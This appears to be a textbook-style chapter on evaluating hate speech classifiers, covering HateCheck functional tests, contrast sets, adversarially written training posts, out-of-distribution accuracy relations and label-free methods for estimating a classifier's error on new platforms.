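*HateCheck* uses functional tests, a method from software engineering that checks separately each thing a program should be able to do, without looking at how it works. Paul Röttger and colleagues started with 59 abilities, drawn from earlier research on classifiers' errors and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote hate speech to condemn it.

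The team kept 29 of the 59. They dropped abilities that need context beyond a single English text, and abilities where people disagree about the right answer, such as judging hateful jokes. Eighteen of the remaining tests contain hateful cases. The other 11 contain harmless cases that share words with hateful ones, as in these pairs:

| Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants." | "I love immigrants." |
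| "Immigrants are disgusting." | "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." |
| "You immigrants make me sick." | "You make me sick." |

Most cases come from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name of a group. The team filled the gap with women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants in turn, and used other templates for slurs. The 460 templates produced 3,495 cases, and the team wrote another 406 individually.

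Five annotators then labelled each case. At least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of cases. The team removed the remaining 22 cases and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728. Mislabelled cases are therefore unlikely to explain a low score, but the tests also leave out the borderline posts that moderators find hardest.

Templates make the tests look larger than they are. A test with 140 cases seems to consist of 20 sentences, each repeated with seven different groups named. If a classifier treats all seven versions of a sentence alike, they count as one result, just as copied posts would. A score of 50% then has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points instead of 8.

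### What the classifiers of 2020 got wrong

Röttger's team tested two versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets, and two commercial systems, Perspective API and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each got right on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
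| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Slur used as an insult | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Slur reclaimed by its targets | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless swearing | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
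| Quoting hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Praise for a group | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| All 3,728 cases | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Only Perspective scored higher than 68.8%, which a program would get by flagging every case. SiftNinja did well on praise and negated hate because it flagged very little. A high score on one test therefore means little without the score on a test of the opposite kind.

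The other three systems did well on harmless swearing, so they were not simply flagging every rude word. But they treated a group's name near words like "die" or "scum" as hateful, regardless of how those words were used.

The two versions of BERT had almost the same macro-F1 on their own held-out test sets, 70.8 and 70.3. On neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims", the Davidson version classified 20.6% correctly and the Founta version 58.7%. Both versions had the same architecture, so the training data must account for most of the difference.

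The templates also show how a classifier treats different groups, because the sentences differ only in the group they name. The Davidson version was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other six groups. The low figure for women may reflect the training labels more than a failure to learn, because sexist tweets in the Davidson data tend to be labelled offensive and so counted as non-hateful.

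### Small edits that change the label

An existing test set can be extended in a similar way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the creators of a dataset take some of its test examples and edit each one slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. The edited versions of an example x form its contrast set, a sample from

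{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct label for x′, d measures the distance between two texts and ε is small. In practice, Gardner and colleagues let experts judge which edits are small enough. They call a model consistent on an example if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

They illustrate the problem with a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the answer is yes. A model can use these words as a shortcut and still score well on the test set, because a random split leaves the same pattern in both the training and test data.

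An edit breaks the pattern by changing a post's correct label while keeping the telltale word. The keyword classifier from the opening section had 90% accuracy on its own dataset. Suppose an expert rewrites each hateful post that contains the keyword as a harmless one that still contains it. The classifier flags both versions and is right about one. Any classifier that relies only on features the edit leaves unchanged also gives both versions the same label. It therefore gets exactly half of the posts right and has a consistency of zero, however high its held-out score.

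Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, none about hate speech, and tested models that were at or near the best available. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
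| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Each film review is paired with one version that an expert edited to reverse its verdict. The model misclassified about 6% of the originals and 16% of the edited reviews, and it misclassified at least one review in 22% of pairs. Since 6% and 16% add up to 22%, almost no pairs can contain two errors. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, the model gave both reviews the same label despite their opposite verdicts.

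The edited examples were not much harder for people to label than the originals. On four datasets, members of the team labelled examples that other members had edited. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% for the originals and 93.9% for the edited versions, and the largest drop on any dataset was 6.8 percentage points. Editing was also fairly quick, taking one to three minutes per example for most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples.

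Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the examples would then reflect that model's quirks. Other researchers build test sets by deliberately looking for such quirks.

### Posts written to fool the current classifier

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, employed 20 trained annotators over four months to write posts that a classifier would get wrong. The first classifier was RoBERTa trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries. The annotators typed posts into a website, saw at once whether the classifier was right, and adjusted their next attempts. Other annotators checked the labels. The researchers then retrained the classifier with the new posts, and the annotators tried to fool the new version.

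From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of other entries with small edits that reversed the label, as in a contrast set. In the last two rounds, the annotators also drew on real hateful forums for ideas. The final dataset (DynaHate in earlier sections) has 41,255 entries, 54% of which are hateful.

The table shows how often the classifier in use in each round mislabeled that round's new entries. The last column gives that classifier's macro-F1 on HateCheck, as Di Bonaventura and colleagues later measured it.

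| Round | Entries | Error rate | Error rate, hateful | Error rate, not hateful | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% | 62 |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 83 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 92 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% | 95 |

The drop in error rate from 54.7% to 34.3% is hard to interpret. It may understate how much the classifiers improved, because the annotators got better at fooling them. But part of the drop may come from the edited entries added after the first round. Annotators wrote these without seeing the classifier's answers, so the entries were less carefully targeted at its weaknesses.

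The four classifiers can be compared more clearly on a fixed test set of fourth-round posts, which none of them had trained on. Macro-F1 was 60.9 for the first two classifiers, 74.8 for the third and 76.0 for the fourth. The first round's posts therefore made no difference on this test, although they coincided with a rise of about 21 points on HateCheck. Most of the gain on the fourth-round posts appeared after the second round, which was the first to include edited pairs.

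About half of each test set came from annotators who had written nothing in the training set. Vidgen and colleagues had first tested the second-round classifier on posts by annotators whose writing was also in its training data, and it did well. Its performance dropped substantially once they held some annotators out. A classifier can learn people's writing habits even when those people are trying to be unpredictable.

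HateCheck was not a fully independent test of these classifiers. Two researchers, Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem, worked on both projects, and the second-round annotators had a list of weaknesses to exploit, similar to HateCheck's. Some annotators also wrote many sentences from a single template until the researchers banned the practice. Twenty-one entries matched HateCheck cases when capitals and punctuation were ignored. None of this explains the rise from 62 to 83, because the first round came before the list.

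The labels also became less certain. Agreement among annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 and 0.52 in the last two, when more of the hate was subtle. Some of the classifier's errors in those rounds may be on posts that people would also disagree about.

### How newer models score

The best language models now classify nearly all HateCheck cases correctly. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models that Paschalides and colleagues tested in 2026. They gave each model the dataset's definition of hate speech but did not train it on any of these datasets. Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, CoPE is trained to apply written policies, and Decider is a small open model.

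| Model | HateCheck | DynaHate | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.6 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.4 | 85.8 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Jev | 96.0 | 82.6 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
| CoPE | 93.6 | 82.6 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| Decider | 73.0 | 58.6 | 67.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 41.6 | 22.0 |

HateCheck no longer separates the two OpenAI models, whose scores on it differ by 0.2 points. Their scores differ by almost 4 points on DynaHate and about 10 on HateXplain. HateCheck does separate strong models from weak ones, but a team that used it to choose a model for the Measuring Hate Speech dataset would have rejected Decider, which scored 11 points higher than the next best of the six models on that dataset.

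The test cases may have been in some of these models' training data, because HateCheck has been public since 2020. Scores also depend on the question a model is asked. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each text was "toxic" or "respectful", and its macro-F1 on HateCheck was only 73.9. HateCheck labels "Artists are parasites to our society" as not hateful because artists are not a protected group, but "toxic" is a reasonable answer to the question GPT-4o was asked.

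Smaller models still vary widely. *xList-Hate* prompted eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and their AUC on HateCheck ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. All eight had higher AUCs, up to 0.96, when they answered ten narrower questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group, and a small decision tree combined the answers. Older models trained on collected posts did much worse on HateCheck. After training on HateXplain, BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.87 on that dataset but 0.57 to 0.60 on HateCheck.

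Versions in other languages are harder. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its results, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 model ranged from 24% to 94% across tests, and that of a DeepSeek model from 7% to 100%. DeepSeek mostly did well where o3 did worse, which is the pattern we would see if o3 flagged many more posts. On one test, none of seven models, including o3 and Google's Gemini, got more than 26% right.

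### Errors without frequencies

A written test can show that a classifier makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how many such mistakes it will make on a platform. Perspective wrongly flagged 84.4% of the HateCheck cases that quote hate in order to condemn it. Suppose a platform has a million harmless posts, 500 of which quote hate in this way, and Perspective flags 84.4% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would wrongly flag about 5,400 posts, and 8% of them would be quotations. If there were 10,000 such quotations, they would make up 63% of the wrongly flagged posts. HateCheck's 173 cases of this kind were written for the test, so their number can't be used to estimate how common such posts are on a platform.

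A platform may reasonably give some rare errors more weight than their frequency alone would justify. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags reclaimed slurs and people's replies to abuse harms members of the groups it is supposed to protect.

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Röttger's team and Gardner and colleagues both warn that a good score shows only that a classifier lacks particular weaknesses. HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have one clear meaning, so a classifier can handle all of them and still fail on a long, ambiguous reply. In *HATEDAY*, by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), classifiers that did well on functional tests did poorly on random tweets, though much of that gap arises because hate speech is rare.

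Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers avoid the problem of prevalence, because all four can be compared on the same collected posts. From the first classifier to the fourth, macro-F1 rose from 62 to 95 on HateCheck. In Di Bonaventura and colleagues' results, it rose only from 69.9 to 70.8 on HateXplain and from 61.5 to 64.9 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and it did not rise on the dated comments from Singapore. Conflicting definitions may limit how high these scores can go, but GPT-6 Sol scored 77.6 on HateXplain, so there was some room for improvement.

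Posts written to be difficult for classifiers may resemble each other. Paschalides and colleagues found that DistilBERT scored 84.5 on HateCheck after training on DynaHate, which also consists of posts written for this purpose, but 33.4 after training on HateXplain, which consists of posts collected from social media. People who write difficult examples tend to think of the same difficulties, such as negation, quotation and odd spelling, and these may not be what makes most collected posts hard to classify.

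### Deciding what to fix

Written tests are useful because they point to a remedy. A macro-F1 of 70.8 doesn't identify what a developer should fix, but 12.8% accuracy on negated hate suggests adding sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" to the training data. Röttger's team recommend this kind of targeted addition but warn that it may introduce new biases.

Vidgen and colleagues' second classifier got 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones. It did worse on harmless cases than the classifier it replaced, but its overall score was higher, so the overall score alone would have hidden the decline. By the fourth version, the figure for harmless cases was 93%. Across the last three rounds, annotators' threats fooled the classifiers 18% of the time, compared with 46% for subtle hostility and 55% for praise of hateful people or acts. Examples of the last two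 were therefore more useful for training the next version.

A test loses its value once developers train on sentences like the ones in it, because the classifier may learn the templates instead of the ability being tested. Developers can guard against this by training on examples from one set of templates and testing on templates written by someone else. To decide which weaknesses to fix first, they can also label a random sample of their platform's posts and count the classifier's errors in each of HateCheck's categories.

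## Predicting performance on new text without labels

Labelling new posts takes time and money, so a team might hope to avoid it. Even if held-out scores are too high, they could still rank classifiers correctly, which would be enough for choosing one. A platform also has many unlabelled posts, and several methods use them to estimate how far a classifier's score will fall.

### A second test set for ImageNet

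The best evidence that held-out scores rank models correctly comes from image recognition. Researchers had competed for almost ten years on the same test images from two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because they used the scores to choose between models, much of the apparent progress could have been overfitting to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested this by running old and recent models on closely matching new images for both benchmarks.

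Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 10 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. The much older AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

The drop can have three causes. Write L for a model's error, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the distributions they came from. Then

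L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test set, the second is the effect of the difference between the two distributions, and the third, which is small here, is the effect of random variation in which new images were sampled.

If adaptation were the main cause, recent models should have lost more than old ones, because their developers had more earlier results on the same test images to build on. In fact they lost less. A straight line fitted to the ImageNet results gives

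new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so each point of progress on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The comparison can't rule out a kind of overfitting that costs every model the same number of points, since that would leave the slope unchanged.

The difference in distribution seems to come largely from how often online workers selected each candidate image as showing a given object. The researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, in which workers had selected the average image 73%, 85% or 93% of the time, and removed mislabelled images from all three. Average accuracy differed from that on the original test set by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points, respectively. Accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on each new version well, so the order of the models was much more stable than their scores.

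Hate speech test sets are smaller, so chance inflates the best score in a comparison by more. Suppose a team tests 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 80% and a true recall of 60%, on 2,000 posts, 116 of them hateful. If the classifiers made their errors independently, the highest accuracy would on average be 1.7 percentage points too high, and the highest recall would be 8.5 points too high. Real classifiers share many errors, which makes both figures smaller.

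### A straight line between old and new accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in larger shifts, such as satellite photographs from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained more than 3,000 models, all on images, and compared each model's held-out accuracy with its accuracy on the new distribution. The points lay closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces a percentage with the matching position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The relation is

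Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation and u and v are constants for each pair of distributions. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% on the satellite photographs. Methods as different as nearest-neighbour search and large neural networks fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line but not above it.

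The ImageNet researchers had already described a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill s and classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

After the probit transformation, accuracy on either test set is a straight-line function of s, so the two accuracies are straight-line functions of each other. The researchers present this only as an illustration, but it helps show when the line might fail, because it assumes that a single number, s, describes a model's skill on both test sets. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has, in effect, one skill level where the shortcut works and another where it doesn't. Two classifiers can then have the same held-out accuracy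 but very different accuracy on new data.

### When better held-out scores mean worse performance

Miller and colleagues found such a case in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed that better performance on familiar data can even accompany worse performance on new data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the hospitals seen in training did worse on the new hospital. The pattern was clearest when they used a training method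 that pushes models to rely on different features from one another.

They found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets. One dataset consists of scientific abstracts, which a small BERT model sorted into 172 subject categories. The versions of the model that did best on papers from the training period were not the best on papers from another period.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these cases because of how they chose models. Researchers often train every model for the same number of passes, or keep only the versions with the highest held-out scores. Either choice removes most of the variation in held-out accuracy, which makes a trade-off impossible to see. When Teney and colleagues restricted their Camelyon17 results to models trained for ten passes and combined all the networks, the inverse pattern disappeared. They don't claim to know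 how common such trade-offs are.

They also proved that, in a simple linear model, adding a feature lowers the error on old data but raises it on new data if the feature's relation to the outcome changes enough between the two. A search keyword in a hate speech dataset could easily be such a feature. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data. Hate speech datasets have both shortcuts and many questionable labels, so the results on ordinary photographs may not carry over to them.

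### The relation in toxic comments and other text

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the relation on text in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, using a benchmark called BOSS. It covers five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. The researchers chose the test datasets partly because a trained model did badly on them. For toxicity, the training dataset is Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news articles. The test datasets are the Implicit Hate Corpus, ToxiGen and AdvCivil, which contains comments from Civil Comments with typos and distracting sentences added to mislead a classifier.

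The researchers varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, and plotted held-out accuracy on Civil Comments against accuracy on each test set. As held-out accuracy rose, accuracy on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen rose roughly linearly, while accuracy on AdvCivil fell. They suggest that models with higher held-out accuracy relied more on shortcuts, and that the changes in AdvCivil removed those shortcuts.

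Another explanation may be that the test sets contain different proportions of toxic comments. T0-3B, a model that Yuan and colleagues prompted without training, correctly classified 10.6% of Civil Comments and 80.9% of AdvCivil. LLaMA, prompted with a few examples, correctly classified 89.7% and 20.2%. These near-opposite scores suggest that T0-3B flagged almost everything and LLaMA almost nothing. If so, T0-3B's accuracy on each test set roughly equals the proportion of toxic comments in it. The table uses these proportions to estimate the accuracy of two useless programs, one that flags every comment and one that flags none. It compares them with the published accuracy of T5-large, a language model that the researchers trained on Civil Comments.

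| Test set | Flag everything (inferred) | Flag nothing (inferred) | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 11% | 89% | 87.2% |
| AdvCivil | 81% | 19% | 57.5% |
| Implicit Hate | 38% | 62% | 63.8% |
| ToxiGen | 44% | 56% | 68.8% |

A model that moves from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing gains accuracy on Civil Comments, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen and loses it on AdvCivil, without learning anything about toxicity. This would explain at least part of the positive and negative relations between accuracy on Civil Comments and accuracy on the other datasets. The published plots cover about the range this would produce, with accuracies from roughly 10% to 90% on Civil Comments and 20% to 80% on AdvCivil. T5-large is slightly less accurate on Civil Comments than a program that flags nothing, and less than 2 points more accurate on Implicit Hate. A plot of recall against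 the false-positive rate would show whether models that are better on Civil Comments are really better on the other datasets.

Other tasks in the benchmark have less of this problem, and the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new datasets varied among them. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the new datasets first fell as held-out accuracy rose, then rose with it. Yuan and colleagues think models learn shortcuts first, such as counting shared words, and understand the task better later. In sentiment analysis, accuracy on the new datasets always rose with held-out accuracy, but much faster once held-out accuracy passed about 85%. A gain of 2 points on the held-out test can therefore go with a loss, a small gain or a large gain on new datasets, depending on the task and on how good the model already is.

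*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, uses Civil Comments to test for a different weakness, poor performance on comments that mention particular identities. The training and test comments come from different articles but the same platform. For comments that mention each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, the benchmark measures the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches and the share of harmless ones that it lets through. The score is the lowest of these 16 figures.

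As with the identity terms discussed earlier, many errors on one group may barely lower overall accuracy, but they would sharply lower accuracy on the worst group. Teney and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned a small BERT on this task, the two measures usually peaked at different stages of training. A team that stopped training at the highest overall held-out accuracy would therefore tend to miss the version with the highest accuracy on the worst group.

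Results from hate speech detection are mixed. Di Bonaventura and colleagues' 20 models ranked in much the same order on undated benchmarks as on the dated comments, at least when the rankings were recalculated from the published scores. But Cheremetiev and colleagues' models had similar held-out scores but very different scores on other datasets, and Søgaard and colleagues found a tagger that was better on random splits but worse on new text. Held-out scores seem good enough to reject a weak classifier, but a lead of a few points is poor evidence that one good classifier will beat another on a new platform.

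### Reweighting the old test posts

Even a correct ranking can't tell a platform whether its best classifier is good enough to use. Importance weighting estimates the error on new posts by giving more weight to old test posts of a kind that is now more common. The weight of a text x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and the estimated error over n old test posts is

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · eᵢ

where eᵢ is 1 if the classifier got post i wrong and 0 otherwise. A text that is three times as common on the new platform counts three times. Multiplying by the weight cancels the old probability of each text and substitutes the new one, so the estimate is correct on average if the shift is pure covariate shift.

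For the keyword classifier from the opening section, half of the posts in the dataset contain the keyword, but only 10% of posts on the platform do. Old test posts with the keyword therefore get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the others get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The method then predicts an accuracy of 90%, close to the true 89.5%, but it also predicts a precision of 90%, when the true precision is 40%. The weights correct for how often the keyword appears, but not for posts with the keyword being less often hateful on the platform.

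With real posts, the weights are harder to find because almost every text is unique. A common solution is to train a second classifier to tell new posts from old ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an old test post a probability p of being new, that post's weight is p/(1 − p).

This works badly when the two sets are easy to tell apart. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how many equally weighted posts would be about as informative, is

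(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the keyword example, 1,000 test posts have an effective sample size of about 610. If just five of them resemble posts on the new platform and share 90% of the total weight, the effective sample size is about 6. Fomin's classifier could nearly always identify which dataset a prompt came from, so a few posts could also dominate the estimate when a team moves between datasets. If the test set contains no posts of some new kind, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

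### Counting low-confidence posts

Average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the classifier's own confidence in each label. A team first applies the classifier to labelled validation posts from the old source. It then chooses a threshold t so that the share of posts with confidence below t equals the share that the classifier got wrong:

share of validation posts with confidence < t = validation error

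The estimated error on the new source is the share of new posts with confidence below the same threshold.

Suppose the classifier gets 100 of 1,000 validation posts wrong. The team sets the threshold just above the 100th-lowest confidence score, say at 0.71. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.71 on 2,200 of 10,000 unlabelled posts from a new platform, the predicted error is 22%.

The method depends on the number of posts below the confidence threshold rising and falling with the number of errors. Those posts don't have to be the misclassified ones. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities either, because a classifier that is always overconfident gets a higher threshold. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, mostly on images, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

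This method can fail when the classifier relies on a keyword as a shortcut. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 posts on the new platform are harmless but contain the keyword, and the classifier flags all of them with a confidence of 0.97. The other 700 resemble the validation posts, so 70 of them fall below the threshold and the classifier gets 70 of them wrong. The predicted error is 7%, lower than the 10% on the validation posts, and average confidence is higher, but the true error is 37%.

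The method can also fail in the other direction, if unfamiliar slang lowers the classifier's confidence in labels that are still correct.

In 2019, Elsahar and Gallé tested several ways of predicting such drops. Besides using confidence, they measured how easily a program can tell old texts from new ones. They also trained a new classifier on the old classifier's labels for the new texts, then tested it on the old labelled data. If the old classifier labelled the new texts badly, the new one should do badly too. The best predictions of the drop were off by about 2 points for the sentiment of reviews and 1 point for tagging parts of speech. But product reviews use much the same words of praise and complaint whatever the product, so confident errors are probably rarer there than in hate speech detection.

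### Comparing several classifiers with each other

Another signal is how often classifiers agree, which can be measured without labels. Two classifiers that differ only in their random starting points will usually agree on easy posts and sometimes disagree on hard ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy on old and new data follows Miller and colleagues' straight line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow nearly the same line. A team can therefore find the line from unlabelled posts and use it to predict accuracy.

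For example, a team trains several classifiers. One pair gives the same label to 92% of the old test posts and 83% of the new posts, and another pair agrees on 86% and 75%. After the probit transformation, these become the points (1.41, 0.95) and (1.08, 0.67). The line through them has a slope of about 0.86 and an intercept of about −0.26. A classifier with a held-out accuracy of 90%, which is 1.28 on this scale, should then score about

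0.86 × 1.28 − 0.26 ≈ 0.85

on the new posts, or 80% when converted back. A real team would fit the line to many pairs instead of two.

Agreement between classifiers indicates accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If they all learned to rely on the same keyword from the same dataset, they would flag the same harmless posts, and high agreement would look like high accuracy. Prompting several language models may not avoid this problem, since the four in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* shared many of their errors.

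### Identical posts with different correct labels

No method that predicts accuracy from unlabeled text alone can work in every case, because the same posts can have different correct labels on different platforms. Imagine two platforms with the same posts, 30% of which contain a slur that never appeared in the training data. On one platform, outsiders use it as an insult, and all of those posts are hateful. On the other, the people it refers to use it among themselves, and none are. A classifier flags every post with the slur and classifies 90% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 93% on the first platform and 63% on the second.

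Any method that uses only the old data, the classifier and the new unlabelled posts will give the same estimate for both platforms, because these inputs are identical. An estimate of 78% would be 15 points off in each case, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data.

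Each method therefore relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from unlabelled posts. Importance weighting assumes that a given text keeps its label and that the old test set includes every kind of new post. Thresholded confidence assumes that the share of low-confidence posts still matches the error rate. The agreement method assumes that agreement between classifiers follows the same line as their accuracy.

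A well-known result from learning theory separates what unlabelled posts can reveal from what they can't. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived an upper limit on a classifier's error on new data. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ · d + λ

Here h is the classifier, which belongs to some family of possible classifiers. To find ½ · d, take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on old posts with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest difference for any pair is ½ · d, and a team can estimate it without labels. The joint-error term λ is the lowest total error that any one classifier in the family can have on the old and new data together:

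λ = min over h* of [ error_old(h*) + error_new(h*) ]

λ is large when no single classifier can do well on both sources, as when two datasets label sexist tweets differently. Estimating λ requires labels for the new posts. The first two terms are the same for both imaginary platforms, so any difference between their limits comes from λ.

The limit is often too high to be useful even when λ is known. A simple family has four rules based only on the keyword: flag posts with it, flag posts without it, flag everything and flag nothing. In the opening section's example, the keyword rule has an error of 10% on the dataset. The largest change in disagreement is 40 points, because the share of posts with the keyword falls from 50% to 10%. The keyword rule is still the best single rule for both sources, so λ is 10% + 10.5% = 20.5%. The limit is 10% + 40% + 20.5% = 70.5%, but the true error on the platform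 is 10.5%. Miller and colleagues point out that limits of this kind restrict how far new accuracy can be from old accuracy, but don't predict the regular line they observed.

### Drift monitors for toxic comments

A team that can't estimate accuracy can still watch for signs of change. A drift monitor compares each new batch of posts with an earlier one and raises an alarm when a measurement changes too much. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on a small language model that detects toxic comments. Four of their measurements need no labels: the mix of letter sequences in the text, the model's average uncertainty, the average toxicity it predicts and the share of comments it flags. The others use human labels to track both attacks on identity groups and toxic comments that the model missed.

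In one experiment, the model trained on earlier Civil Comments and then classified comments from 2017. None of the four label-free monitors raised an alarm. The share of comments the model flagged, for example, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. But toxic comments the model missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments, and attacks on identity groups rose by about 3 points. Xin and colleagues conclude that general monitors overlook changes that matter for safety. However, the monitors that did raise an alarm used human labels, which a platform lacks when new posts arrive. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or other indirect signals in practice, but they did not test these.

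The decline that the label-free monitors missed was also fairly small. The published figures imply that about half of the later comments were toxic. If half of the earlier comments were also toxic, recall fell from about 87% to 84.5%.

In the other experiment, the model was trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments and tested on entries from DynaHate. This time three of the four label-free monitors raised an alarm, and the fourth, which tracks letter sequences, came close. The model could barely distinguish hateful entries from harmless ones. Its published recall and accuracy imply that it flagged 71% of the hateful entries and 63% of the harmless ones.

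The two experiments suggest that label-free monitors can detect a collapse in performance but may miss a gradual decline. Because the model got worse in both, the experiments don't show how often such monitors raise false alarms. False alarms are likely, since text can change a lot without causing errors, as in Larson and Shah's split of film reviews by length.

Similar monitoring is possible for language models that answer users' requests. Seegmiller and Preum compared several label-free measures of shift in those requests with the quality of models' answers in 192 settings. Models trained on other requests lost an average of 73% of comparisons against models trained on requests like those in the test. The loss rate was 88% when the training and test requests came from different groups of users. Over time, the measured shift and the loss rate rose together, so a growing shift is a reasonable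 signal to start checking answers.

### What a small labelled sample adds

Labelling a few posts can expose the worst failures of these methods. In the keyword example, thresholded confidence predicted an error rate of 7%, but the true rate was 37%. If the team labelled 50 random posts from the new platform, it would find about 18 errors instead of the predicted three or four.

Labels can also correct an estimate instead of replacing it. Let gⱼ be 1 if new post j falls below the confidence threshold and 0 if not, and let eⱼ be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. The team calculates the average of g over all N new posts, then adds the average difference between e and g in a random labelled sample of n:

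estimated error = (1/N) · Σ gⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (eⱼ − gⱼ)

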